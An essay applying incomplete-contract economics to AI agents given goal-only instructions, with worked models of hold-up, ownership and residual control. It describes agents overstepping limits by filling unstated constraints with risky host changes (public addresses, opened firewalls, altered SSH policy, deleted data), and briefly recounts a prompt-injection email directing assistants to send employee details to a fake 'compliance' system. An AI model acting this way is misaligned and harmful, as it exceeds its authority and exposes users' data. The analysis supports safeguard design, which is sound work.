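# Incomplete contracts and goal-only instructions: who decides how an AI agent carries out a task

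## Goal-only instructions and the gaps they leave

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, edit files and change settings. People usually tell it what result they want and leave the method to it. *When Convenience Becomes Risk* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical request, "Make this app accessible to my collaborators", to show how an innocent goal can lead to a security problem. Economists study agreements with gaps of this kind in the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman began in 1983 and Hart developed further with John Moore. The theory is about who has the right to decide what the agreement leaves out.

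Suppose the app is a small web program running on the user's own computer. The agent could create a temporary, password-protected link and send it to the collaborators. Or it could give the app a permanent public address and open the firewall, which blocks unwanted outside traffic. Both plans let the collaborators use the app by the afternoon, but the second also lets anyone else who finds the address use it indefinitely.

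A user whose collaborators are two hundred volunteers in several countries would type the same seven words. That user may have no use for a link that expires on Friday, and may have wanted the permanent address all along, even if any sensible assistant would pick the link.

### From the goal to the changed machine

Lu and colleagues call this sort of system a host-acting agent, meaning an AI system that changes a user's computing environment itself, through commands, files, settings or network services. The host is the machine the agent works on. A host-acting agent can open a firewall itself, while a chatbot that explains how to open one leaves the last step to a person, who may decide against it.

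A goal-only instruction states the result wanted but not the acceptable ways of reaching it. It omits process constraints, which are limits on how the agent may do the task, such as which files it may touch or whether its changes may persist. Besides requests to share something, Lu and colleagues discuss "fix the deployment so it stops crashing", which asks for recovery but sets no limit on the damage the agent may do to achieve it. An agent could delete stored data, overwrite configuration files or switch off checks, any of which might well stop the crashes.

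A typed request leads to changes on the machine in five stages. First, the user states a goal. Second, the agent interprets the goal by deciding what would count as success, in this case that certain people other than the user can open the app. Third, it plans, breaking the goal into steps and choosing one of the several routes that would achieve it. Fourth, it executes the plan by calling its tools, running commands and rewriting files. Fifth, the host changes, and some of the changes outlast the task. For example, an open port (a numbered channel for network connections) stays open until somebody closes it.

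The agent chooses the unstated limits during planning. It has to, because no command makes an app accessible in general. A command opens a specific port, to some or all addresses, for a set time or until further notice. Lu and colleagues call the agent's choice of an unstated process constraint "semantic completion" and sort its risky forms into six kinds.

The timing matters for security. Many safeguards check an agent's actions one at a time, at execution, such as whether it may run a command or write to a file. By then the agent has already settled on a plan, and it may have permission for every command in the plan with the public address. Lu and colleagues conclude that protection has to begin earlier, when the agent turns a goal into a plan. Their evidence is a qualitative study of recorded runs on one agent system, OpenClaw. They acknowledge that it is not a benchmark, and it cannot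 show how often agents fill gaps badly. The argument about timing does not depend on those runs, though. If anything, it understates the problem, because in practice agents seldom plan once and then execute. They act, look at the result and plan again, so they fill many gaps during a long task, most of them too small for anyone to notice.

### Nobody is attacking

Much of the public discussion of agent security concerns a different danger, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* says that the instructions come from a third party. In one example from 2025, an email about a company restructuring stated that any AI assistant processing the mailbox had full authorization to retrieve an employee's details and submit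 them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

The collaborators request involves no such email. The user is honest, the goal is benign, and a filter for hostile text would find only the user's own sentence. OpenAI divides attacks into a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. When an agent opens a firewall to please its user, the sink is present but there is no attacker at the source. Defences at the source therefore do nothing about a badly chosen plan, but defences at the sink, such as asking for confirmation before a dangerous action, help against both bad plans and attacks.

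Researchers have begun to test for this separately. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes evaluations in which the instruction is benign and the environment need not contain an attacker. In one failure it mentions, an agent trying to configure a single user changes the whole machine's login policy for SSH, a standard tool for remote access. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes its test from earlier ones more sharply. The existing benchmark τ-bench gives the agent an explicit policy and a clear instruction, and scores whether the agent follows the policy. The newer test holds the rule fixed and makes the instruction vague, so the agent must decide whether to act, what to act on, and how far to go.

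### Agreements with missing terms

An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not say what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Almost all real contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably do not intend delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but they wrote down neither exception. The paper compares contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules by which developers train some AI systems. The comparison also fits a user's request fairly well, although a request is far shorter than either, and the user may not think of it as an agreement.

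When a contract has gaps, somebody has to fill them. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that he and Grossman came to see one question as critical: "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this right the residual control right and proposed that owning an asset means holding it. Hart (1989), in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, says the owner may use an asset in any way "not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom, or any law". The right is residual because it covers only the uses that contract, custom and law leave open, which may be many or none.

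For example, a tenant may want to paint the living room dark green when the lease covers rent, the deposit and pets but not paint. Who decides depends first on the law, which differs from place to place, and only then on the landlord's ownership.

Wisconsin law fills this gap with a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Without a signed agreement to the contrary, a tenant may not decorate or make any other physical change to the premises unless the landlord consents first. In France, by contrast, a landlord cannot object to a tenant's repainting the walls as long as the work does not transform the dwelling, according to *Droits et obligations*, a leaflet from the French housing-advice agency ADIL.

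Ontario law leaves a real gap. Steps to Justice's *Painting for personal choice* explains that the law is unclear on whether a landlord may refuse permission to paint just because they dislike the colour. Hart's definition would give that decision to the landlord, but an Ontario tribunal doesn't have to follow an economist's definition.

The same order of inquiry applies to tasks on a computer. If an employer's security policy forbids public addresses, neither the employee nor the agent gets to decide whether to use one, even if the request didn't mention them.

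### Three questions about one gap

A gap in an instruction raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the user would want, who has the right to decide, and who actually decides.

When an agent has to fill in a constraint, it must guess what its user would want, and users' preferences differ. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants the details shared.

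The agent may never learn whether it guessed right. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can predict whether an action will stay under budget and later confirm it, but can't confirm in the same way that the action was what the user wanted, because users' later reactions are noisy and depend heavily on how things turned out. A user who discovers the app's public address after a quiet month may not mind, but after a break-in the same user will insist that nobody could have wanted it. The paper goes rather far in concluding that there is no ground truth about intent at all, since a user who is asked beforehand whether strangers should be able to reach the app will usually give a plain answer. When nobody has asked, though, the agent can only estimate what the user wants.

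Being able to do something does not give an agent the right to decide to do it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could technically construct a valid order to a stockbroker, even though the limits on its authority prohibit placing one. Likewise, an agent with an administrator's password can open the firewall, but it may do so only if somebody with authority over the machine has allowed it. Correctly guessing what the user wants does not give the agent the right to decide either. If the agent publishes the app and the user is delighted, the agent has served the user's wishes, but the decision may still not have been the agent's to make.

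*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but a boss who knows little about the options will approve it for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency both tend to increase the subordinate's real authority. A user who is supervising several agents at once, and who reads only that the collaborators can now open the app, is in much the same position as the overloaded boss.

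In one respect, the user is in a weaker position than the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. There, the subordinate makes a recommendation and the boss then chooses, whereas an agent acting on the host computer with the necessary permissions may act first and report afterwards. A tenant can also act before the landlord has decided. Eichner (2011), in *Is a tenant allowed to repaint an apartment?*, advised a Californian property supervisor that if a tenant has already painted, the landlord can treat the paint as damage and charge for it when the tenant leaves. The landlord still has a right, but it is now a claim for money, and the apartment stays painted in the meantime. Similarly, if an agent opened a port a month ago, the computer's owner can close it but cannot take back whatever strangers copied while it was open.

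The three answers can be three different parties. Suppose an employee uses an agent on a company laptop. The employee would like the app to have a public address, the company's security team has the right to decide whether it gets one, and the agent makes the decision while planning, before either of them has thought about it.

The economic theory of incomplete contracts is mainly about who has the right to decide. Hart illustrates it with General Motors and Fisher Body, a firm that made car bodies for General Motors. Their contract might leave open how fast Fisher's production line should run. Under the theory, whoever owns the line makes that choice, whatever speed General Motors would have liked, and a formal model shows how this allocation of control affects each side's willingness to invest in the relationship. Aghion and Tirole extended the approach to effective control. The theory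 is much less useful for working out what a silent user would want, because the parties in Hart's models know their own interests and can bargain over the missing term once they discover the gap.

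## Why contracts and instructions leave things unsaid

Economists disagree about why real contracts have gaps, and Tirole (1999) observed that they had no single agreed way to model them. The cause matters to anyone interpreting a gap, because a term the writer omitted to save time calls for different treatment from one the writer never considered.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collected the causes economists have proposed for incomplete contracts. They matched each with a reason why a developer's reward function fails to capture what the developer wants.

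| Why contracts are incomplete | Parallel in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Harmful side effects the designer did not think of |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Engineering and design take effort |
| Nobody can describe a term clearly, or prove a breach to an enforcer | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn the goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
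| The parties expect a third party to complete the contract in a dispute | The designers expect a third party to complete the reward |
| A party gains by staying silent | Designers hide information from a system on purpose, or a system protects its current reward |

The right-hand column is about developers who train a system. A user who types a request has no part in the training, so we need to check whether the parallels also apply to instructions. Some apply much better than others.

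### Unforeseen events

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, there is a vase in its path. The robot ignores it because its reward depends only on moving boxes. The designer had not thought of vases, and no designer could list everything that might turn up.

Users overlook things in much the same way. A user who wants to share an app may have forgotten that its folder also holds a spreadsheet of customers' phone numbers, which the agent is about to publish with everything else. Contract theory mostly deals with events that neither side can know about yet, like the hurricane that destroys a crop of peas after the parties have signed. The spreadsheet, however, is already there when the user types the request. Many surprises in a computing task are facts about the machine that the user has forgotten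 or never knew, and the agent could discover them by listing the folder. Limited foresight therefore explains why the user didn't mention them, but it does little to excuse the agent. Some events do lie in the future. A collaborator may pass the link to a stranger, for example.

### What a clause costs

Thinking of a term and writing it down take effort, so people leave out terms they could have included. Let *p* be the chance that the agent would do the wrong thing without a given clause, *L* the number of minutes that mistake would waste, and *c* the number of minutes needed to write the clause. The clause is worth writing only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

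Suppose any clause takes one minute to write. If the user doesn't specify the wording of the app's web address, there is a 5% chance that the agent will pick wording the user dislikes, which would take 10 minutes to change. Specifying it would save 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes to write the clause, so the user leaves it out. If the user doesn't tell the agent to stay away from the database, the chance of damage is only 1%, but rebuilding the database would take 2,000 minutes, or about four working days. That instruction would save 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 minutes on average, so the user should include it.

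It is sensible to leave the address out of the instructions, even though this will sometimes turn out badly. Thirty clauses like that one would take half an hour to write and save fifteen minutes, so trying to write complete instructions wastes time. But the clause about the database is worth writing if the chance of damage is above one in 2,000, so even a user who is very confident in the agent should include it.

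Writing costs probably don't explain most gaps in actual contracts. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) point out that many contracts don't specify what happens after a breach, even though breach is neither very unlikely nor very hard to describe. Few contracts in 2020 had a clause about pandemics, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart know of no evidence of a rush to add such clauses afterwards, although one might have expected it.

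A user also cannot make this calculation for an option they do not know exists. Someone who has never heard that a shared app can have a permanent public address has no estimate of the risk, so they write nothing about it, just as they would if they thought the risk was trivial.

They could try to find out first. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart describe a 2009 model by Tirole in which the parties know they may be unaware of the best design and can spend resources looking for alternatives. The search may take more time than it saves, though. Suppose that reading about firewalls takes 15 minutes and might turn up a clause as valuable as the one about the database, which is worth 19 minutes after subtracting the minute spent writing it. The reading is worthwhile only if the chance of finding such a clause is above 15/19, or about 79%, and the user can't know that chance. The agent probably has this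 information already and could list the options in seconds.

### Terms that nobody can enforce

Economists call a fact observable but not verifiable when both parties know it but neither could prove it to a court. For example, a builder and a client may both know that the builder rushed the plastering. Parties often leave out terms that depend on such facts, because they couldn't enforce those terms or because disputes would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these terms to goals that no known technique can teach to an AI system.

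This cause applies poorly to instructions. Users don't rely on a court to enforce what they tell an agent, so they can usefully include terms that would be worthless in a contract. "Don't do anything sloppy" takes only a few words to add and may well improve the work, even though nobody could prove a breach. The closest thing to a court is software that blocks forbidden actions. It can enforce "write only to this folder", but it can't enforce "don't break anything important" without some way of telling what is important.

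In another respect, the user is worse off than the client, who can at least see the plaster. A user who never looks at the firewall settings won't notice the open port, let alone be able to prove anything about it.

### Leaving it for later

Parties who expect to know more in a year may sign a short contract now and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this reasoning applies naturally to AI developers, who must choose between releasing a system with a rough reward and waiting until they can design a better one. It applies at least as well to users, who can ask for a web page, look at the result and then ask for a different typeface. This is easier than describing the right typeface in advance.

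Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit to ignoring anything not on the list and bargain later over which listed outcome to choose. An instruction with one constraint on how the task is done is somewhat similar. For example, "Share the app, but don't give it a public address" rules out many plans and leaves the others open.

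In the standard models, the parties find out what has happened and renegotiate before they trade, whereas an agent may act before the user can correct it. This hardly matters for a typeface, which the user can change later, but the user can't change the wording of an invitation that the agent has already emailed to two hundred volunteers. Planning to correct things later is therefore a good reason to leave a step unspecified only if the user will notice the step and can reverse it.

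A contract may also leave a term for a judge to supply. The economic argument for this is that the judge will know more once a dispute has arisen. That argument doesn't support relying on a company's security policy to fill gaps in an employee's instructions to an agent, because an administrator writes the policy before the task exists and knows less about the task than the employee does.

### Silence on purpose

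Someone who proposes a low penalty for breach may reveal that they expect to breach, so they may prefer not to raise the subject. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart accept that such signalling happens but doubt that it explains much. They argue that private information usually distorts a term rather than removing it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the strategic causes of incompleteness apply less obviously to AI, since people don't bargain with machines over rewards. The parallels in their table also have little in common with a user leaving something out of an instruction. But users occasionally have something to hide, and an instruction like "Don't open the folder called Divorce" would reveal the folder's existence to the agent and anyone who reads its logs.

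Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart offer a different explanation for deliberate gaps. In their model, a buyer sometimes needs an extra component for a widget, and the contract can cover some of these situations but not others. In a situation it doesn't cover, the two sides renegotiate over a gain *G*, and each feels entitled to a share of (1 + β)/2, where β measures how far their ideas of fairness favor themselves. Their claims add up to (1 + β)*G*, which exceeds the gain by β*G*. Disappointed parties retaliate by performing badly, which destroys value equal to a fraction θ of this shortfall. If the gain is $100, β is 0.2 and θ is 0.5, each side feels entitled to $60, their claims exceed the gain by $20, and retaliation destroys $10.

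Adding a clause for the situations a contract can cover may increase waste in the situations it can't. Each side can treat a different outcome under the clause as the precedent, and picks the one that favours it. If the two sides would otherwise have agreed on a fair split, they do strictly better without the clause.

An instruction about one case can change how an agent interprets silence about the others. An agent told to "stay out of the billing folder" may infer that it is allowed to use every other folder. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*, the principle that naming one thing excludes others. A user who adds one prohibition could therefore end up with less protection elsewhere than a user who adds none.

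### Rules for revising the contract

Parties who know that their contract has gaps might agree in advance on a procedure for filling them. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, concluded that the parties' freedom to cancel the contract and sign a new one severely limits the revisions such a procedure can produce.

Hart gives the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant next door. Suppose their contract says that if they can't agree on a price, no coal changes hands. This threat would keep both sides reasonable if they believed it. But after a disagreement the coal is still worth more to the plant than it costs to dig, so both sides gain by ignoring the clause and trading anyway. They know this from the start, so neither believes the threat.

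Some procedures do survive. In one that Hart recounts from the 1988 paper, the contract mentions no price. Both sides make price offers, the mine delivers the coal, and either side may then sign the other's offer. If nobody signs, the coal counts as a gift. Suppose digging a ton costs $10, the plant offers $10.01 and the mine asks for $15. The plant will never sign the mine's offer, so the mine will sign the plant's to avoid giving the coal away, and the plant gets its coal for $10.01.

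This gives the mine little reason to invest. If its manager finds a way to dig for $8, the plant cuts its offer to $8.01 and captures almost all of the saving. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a gap in a contract to extract better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover.

### Maskin and Tirole's objection

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, disputed the usual explanation of why contracts have gaps, which is that the parties can't describe future goods or actions in advance. In the standard models, the parties can still forecast what they stand to gain or lose, because otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole argued that these forecasts are enough, because the parties can write a contract about payoffs, wait to see what happens, and then describe the action that delivers them.

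In their simplest example, a seller will supply one unit of a good, but nobody can yet say which good will be the right one. The right good will be worth *v* to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. Under the contract, the seller eventually describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller gains only by describing the right good, and the parties can divide the profit however they like through a lump sum paid at the start.

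Writing the contract is harder when it depends on something both sides know but no court can verify, such as the mine's costs. The parties then need a message scheme, a sequence of announcements and challenges in which each side does best by telling the truth. In Hart's version, the mine announces its cost and the plant may challenge it by naming a lower figure. If challenged, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and must say whether it would supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures.

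Suppose the mine announces $12 and the plant says $8, so the test price is $10. A mine whose true cost is $8 would profit by supplying at $10, and by agreeing it proves that it lied. The plant then collects the fine. A mine whose true cost is $12 refuses, and the plant pays a fine for its false challenge. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so the mine tells the truth and nobody ever pays a fine.

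Maskin and Tirole proved that such schemes can achieve the same payoffs as an efficient contract that described everything in advance, under two main conditions. The parties must be able to commit not to renegotiate, and the contract must not depend on facts that affect nobody's payoff by the time the scheme runs. In one of their examples, a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if the worker shirked. Nobody cares about the colour for its own sake, so no scheme can get the parties to reveal it afterwards, and they would have done better if they had foreseen the colours and written "blue" into the contract.

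A user instructing an agent can also write about payoffs. Someone who has never heard of ports can't write a clause about them, but may know that losing four days would be a disaster. The instruction "Do nothing that would take me more than ten minutes to undo" takes less than a minute to type. It protects the database, and it also applies to options the user has never heard of, if the agent can judge how long they would take to undo.

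### The reply

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, offered a model intended to give the theory the rigorous basis that critics said it lacked. Their argument depends on complexity and on the parties' inability to rule out renegotiation. If thousands of goods might turn out to be the right one, a contract that names a few in advance will almost certainly name the wrong ones. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart cite the model as one in which parties facing a complex environment can do better by negotiating later than by contracting beforehand.

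Renegotiation matters because it undermines the fines, as Maskin and Tirole themselves explain. If the plant owes an outsider a fine for a failed challenge, the plant and the mine would both prefer to cancel the contract and share the money. If the fine goes to the mine instead, a mine that has lied has a reason to make a justified challenge fail by refusing to supply at the test price. Maskin and Tirole propose making the size of the fine random, because a lottery can hurt a payer who dislikes risk without being worth anything to the recipient. Hart and Moore have to assume that neither party minds risk to rule out this remedy. They also have to assume that third parties are unavailable and that renegotiation is always possible after the scheme has finished.

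Hart later called these assumptions strong and said he was uncomfortable with them. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their scheme, he also knew of no contract that used one like it. If fully rational parties could solve their problems this way, somebody should have tried, so Hart concluded that people are not fully rational. Maskin and Tirole never recommended their schemes for practical use, and they too thought economists needed a theory of limited rationality. The dispute therefore cast more doubt on explaining contractual gaps with fully rational parties than on the gaps themselves. Limited rationality is also the more believable explanation for gaps in instructions, since a user typing seven words is unlikely to have calculated every payoff.

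### Asking the user

An agent that stops to ask for approval resembles a simplified scheme in Maskin and Tirole's paper. In that scheme, one party proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to reject it and start the full procedure of announcements and challenges. In equilibrium the other party accepts, and nobody has to list the alternatives. Similarly, an agent might inspect the machine and then ask, "I can send a password-protected link that expires on Friday. Shall I?" The agent supplies the details, and the user only has to say yes or no.

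When an agent asks the user a question, however, the safeguards in Maskin and Tirole's scheme are missing. Their proposer behaves well because the other side knows the facts and can challenge a bad proposal at the proposer's expense. The agent pays no fine, and the user often doesn't know the facts. Hart mentions the objection that such schemes can break down when the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect, and between a user and an agent it is usually very imperfect. The question works only if the agent describes the choice fairly and the user understands it. But the question can also inform the user, which a scheme between equally informed parties doesn't need to do. For example, a user who is asked whether the address should stay open after Friday learns that it could.

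Answering questions also takes time. Suppose each answer takes the user two minutes, including the interruption, and always prevents the mistake. Specifying the wording of the web address in advance was not worth the minute it would take. If the agent could recognise the one task in twenty in which its choice would displease the user, and asked only then, its questions would take an average of 0.1 minutes per task and save 0.5. If it couldn't tell and asked every time, they would take 2 minutes per task and still save only 0.5. A question about the database is worthwhile even if the agent asks it every time, because it takes 2 minutes per task and saves 20.

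These calculations leave out the time the agent spends waiting when the user is away. They also hold only if the user reads the question. By the tenth question of the morning, the user may be approving everything unread, and then the question about the database takes a few seconds without saving anything.

### Indifference, ignorance and limits taken for granted

When the agent doesn't ask, it has to work out what the user's silence means. The user may be indifferent. Few people care which port number their app uses, for example, so *L* in the calculation above is close to zero and the agent can choose the number itself.

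The user may instead not know that the choice exists, like the person who has never heard of a permanent public address. The user then has no *p* or *L* in mind for the agent to infer, and the silence is not evidence of what the user would want.

A user may also leave a limit unsaid because they take it for granted, as a homeowner does when they don't tell a house-sitter not to sell the furniture. A user who wants to share an app doesn't add "and don't delete my photographs to make room for it". The loss *L* would be enormous, but the user believes that *p* is almost zero because it seems inconceivable that any agent would do this. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a human mover to walk around the vase because law and custom add implied terms to the contract.

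The typed request is the same in all three cases, but some misreadings do more harm than others. An agent that asks an indifferent user about port numbers wastes two minutes. If it assumes the user is indifferent when the user has taken a limit for granted, the user may lose the photographs. That mistake also undermines the user's reason for leaving the limit unstated, because *p* is tiny only as long as agents don't take silence for permission. If losing the photographs is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, the user should have written the clause once *p* rises above one in 2,000.

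## How residual control rights settle what a contract leaves open

In Hart's example, a power plant has a long-term contract with the coal mine next door. The contract requires pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody listed them all. Ten years later, ash proves to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine can deliver it without breaking the contract.

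The choice of coal therefore belongs to the mine's owner, but the plant can pay the owner to choose differently. Suppose low-ash coal would save the plant $3 million a year and cost the mine an extra $1 million, for a joint gain of $2 million. If they split the gain equally, the plant pays the mine $2 million a year, of which $1 million covers the mine's extra costs and $1 million is its share of the gain. The plant can't easily refuse, because hauling coal from another mine is expensive. This problem is called hold-up, and the plant exposed itself to it by building near the mine.

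If the plant had bought the mine in advance, it could have ordered low-ash coal and dismissed a manager who refused. It would then pay the extra $1 million for digging and keep the whole gain. Because the plant burns low-ash coal either way, ownership has so far changed only who gets the money.

The plant could have asked for a clause letting it choose which part of the mine the coal comes from. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, accept that such a clause would be reasonable for a single decision. But running a mine involves many decisions, each of which may matter in different circumstances, and listing them all costs more than transferring control of everything at once. They call the rights on such a list specific rights, as opposed to residual rights. A user makes a similar choice when deciding whether to grant an agent permissions one at a time or hand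 over an administrator's password.

### Investing before the gap appears

Ownership affects where people build as well as how they divide the money, because they can foresee hold-up. A plant owner who expects to pay a high price for low-ash coal may build halfway between several mines instead, even though transport will then cost more every year.

In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties first agree who will own what. Each side then makes investments that the contract can't specify. Later, the parties learn which decision the contract left out, and by then they can easily describe it, for example as a need for coal with less ash. They bargain over it, knowing that the owner will decide alone if the talks fail, and they split the gains from agreeing.

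The investments have to be ones the parties can't write into the contract. Hart notes that a contract could require the plant to build next to the mine in return for an upfront payment, but might not be able to require a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently. If the parties could contract for the investments, the later decisions, or a transfer of all the resulting benefits, Grossman and Hart's model would give the best result under any owner.

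### The formula

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, gives a compact two-party version of the model. Let *i* be the amount the plant spends on fitting its boiler to the mine's coal. Let *R*(*i*) be the value the plant and the mine's manager create if they trade, and *r*(*i*) the value the plant could get without the manager's cooperation. For simplicity, suppose the manager has nothing to invest and earns nothing if the talks fail.

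Reaching a deal creates an extra *R* − *r*. The plant receives *r* plus half of this, and it has already spent *i*, so its profit is

*r* + ½(*R* − *r*) − *i* = ½*R* + ½*r* − *i*.

The plant keeps investing until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

½*R*′(*i*) + ½*r*′(*i*) = 1.

Here *R*′(*i*) is the trade value that one more dollar of investment adds, and *r*′(*i*) is the amount that dollar adds to the plant's position without a deal. Investment is best for the two parties together when *R*′(*i*) = 1. They do reach a deal, so *r* has no effect on what they jointly earn. But the plant gives *r* half the weight in deciding how much to invest, because a better fallback gets the plant a better price.

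These numbers are illustrative and in thousands of dollars. Let *R* = 20√*i*, so *R*′ = 10/√*i*. Suppose the talks fail. If the plant doesn't own the mine, it has no coal and its special boiler is useless, so *r* = 0. If it owns the mine, it can hire another manager who knows the seams less well, which gives *r* = 12√*i* and *r*′ = 6/√*i*.

| | Investment | Trade value | Net surplus | Plant's profit | Manager's profit |
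|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient investment | 100 | 200 | 100 | – | – |
| Plant does not own the mine | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Plant owns the mine | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |

If the plant doesn't own the mine, it stops investing at 25. Another dollar would create two dollars of value, but the manager would take one of them, so the plant would only break even. Owning the mine raises the plant's investment to 64 and recovers 21 of the 25 in lost surplus.

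The profits in the table don't include the price of the mine. Giving it up costs the manager 18, and owning it is worth 39 to the plant, so both gain from a sale at any price between 18 and 39. The theory therefore predicts that the plant will buy the mine before it chooses a boiler.

The result depends heavily on how good the replacement manager is. If the replacement were as good as the original, *r* would equal 20√*i* and the plant would invest the full 100. If nobody else could run the mine, the plant would again invest only 25, even though it owned the mine, because an indispensable manager could demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal. Hart concludes that buying the mine would then be worth little.

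A better fallback doesn't always lead to more investment. Suppose a plant that doesn't own the mine could sell its site for 20 if bargaining failed, no matter which boiler it had installed. It would get 10 more from the bargaining but would still invest only 25. Ownership encourages investment only if the investment is worth more to someone who controls the asset.

### When both sides invest

Selling the mine to the plant gives the manager less reason to come up with ideas for running it more efficiently. The example leaves out this drawback because its manager, unlike real managers, has nothing to invest. Hart imagines a manager who has such an idea. A manager who owns the mine can carry out the idea and keep the proceeds. After selling the mine, the manager needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand a share in return. In his Nobel lecture slides, Hart adds that the plant could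 even fire the manager and use the idea anyway.

Suppose the manager's ideas follow the same pattern as the boiler, but at half the scale. An investment of *j* makes them worth 10√*j* in trade with the plant, or 6√*j* if the manager owns the mine and sells the coal elsewhere. Selling the mine to the plant then reduces the surplus from the manager's ideas from 24 to 18.75, a loss of 5.25. The surplus from the boiler rises by 21, so the plant should still own the mine. But if the manager's ideas were worth three times as much at each level of investment, the loss would be 47.25, and the manager should keep the mine.

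It would be better still if both sides had an owner's incentives, but they can't both control the same mine. Moore describes assets as bargaining chips, a description he thinks comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Whoever gets a chip invests more, and the other side invests less.

Grossman and Hart argue that if the plant bought the mine, it couldn't make a binding promise to interfere only over ash, though such a promise would protect both investments. This is because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance. If the parties could describe exactly when the plant may step in, they could have put that in the original contract and left the mine with the manager.

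Better monitoring can change which owner is best. VoxEU gives the example of the introduction of computers in trucks. Once computer monitoring has dealt with the driver's side of the problem, only the trucking firm's actions depend much on who owns the truck, so the theory implies that the firm should own it. Hart cites Baker and Hubbard's research on trucking as support for the idea that ownership affects investments that contracts can't cover.

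### Ownership as the power to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to any number of people and assets. They also narrowed the meaning of ownership. In their model, an asset's owner has only the right to exclude other people from using it. For example, the owner of a building decides who may enter, and the owner of a client list decides who may read it.

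Control over an asset therefore brings some power over the people who need it. An employee who needs a machine to be productive will have to bargain with whoever controls access to it, and so has a reason to learn skills that person values. An employee usually pays more attention to an employer's wishes than a grocer does to a customer's because the employer can take away the assets the employee works with, while the customer can only shop elsewhere.

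Hart and Moore acknowledge the peculiar consequence that, in their model, "an employer never has to tell an employee what to do", because employees work out for themselves what will serve them best. The model therefore contains no instructions. It explains why someone might want to please the owner, but not how they find out what the owner wants.

Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, to divide the gains among several people. Each person receives the amount that their joining adds to the project's value, averaged over every order in which the people could join one at a time.

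Their main example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the customer. At a personal cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that only this tycoon will pay for and that is useless on any other boat. The meals would be worth 240 to the tycoon, so the chef ought to learn the cuisine. Other skippers are easy to hire.

If the skipper owns the yacht, all three people are needed to produce the 240. Whoever joins last adds the full 240, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 80. The chef would spend 100 to earn 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can produce the 240 with a different skipper. Whichever of the two joins later adds the 240, so each gets 120, and the chef learns the cuisine.

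The chef would also get 120 if the chef owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can invest too, by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands, which would add 240 to the cruise's value for the tycoon. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to bargain with both the chef and the tycoon, would expect to get only 80, and so would not invest. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper both invest, and the surplus after costs is 280 instead of 140.

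The tycoon should therefore own the yacht despite having no investment to make. Hart and Moore prove the general rule that a person who is indispensable to an asset should own it. Everyone else already needs that person's agreement to benefit from the asset, and a separate owner would only be one more person to pay.

Assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner for a similar reason. Hart and Moore split the yacht into a galley and a hull, and suppose that other customers can also use it. Each of the three people has an investment that would add 240. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each has to share the return on their investment with the other and expects 120. The tycoon has to deal with both and expects 80. If the chef owns the whole yacht, the chef keeps all 240, the tycoon's return rises to 120, and the skipper still expects 120, so nobody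 has less incentive to invest. Hart and Moore's everyday examples include a lock and its key. A modern example would be an encrypted disk and its password.

They reach several other results by counting how many people have to agree. People who have no investment to make and are easily replaced should have no control, because they would take a share of the gains without adding anything. Unrelated assets should have separate owners. No more than one person should have a veto over any asset.

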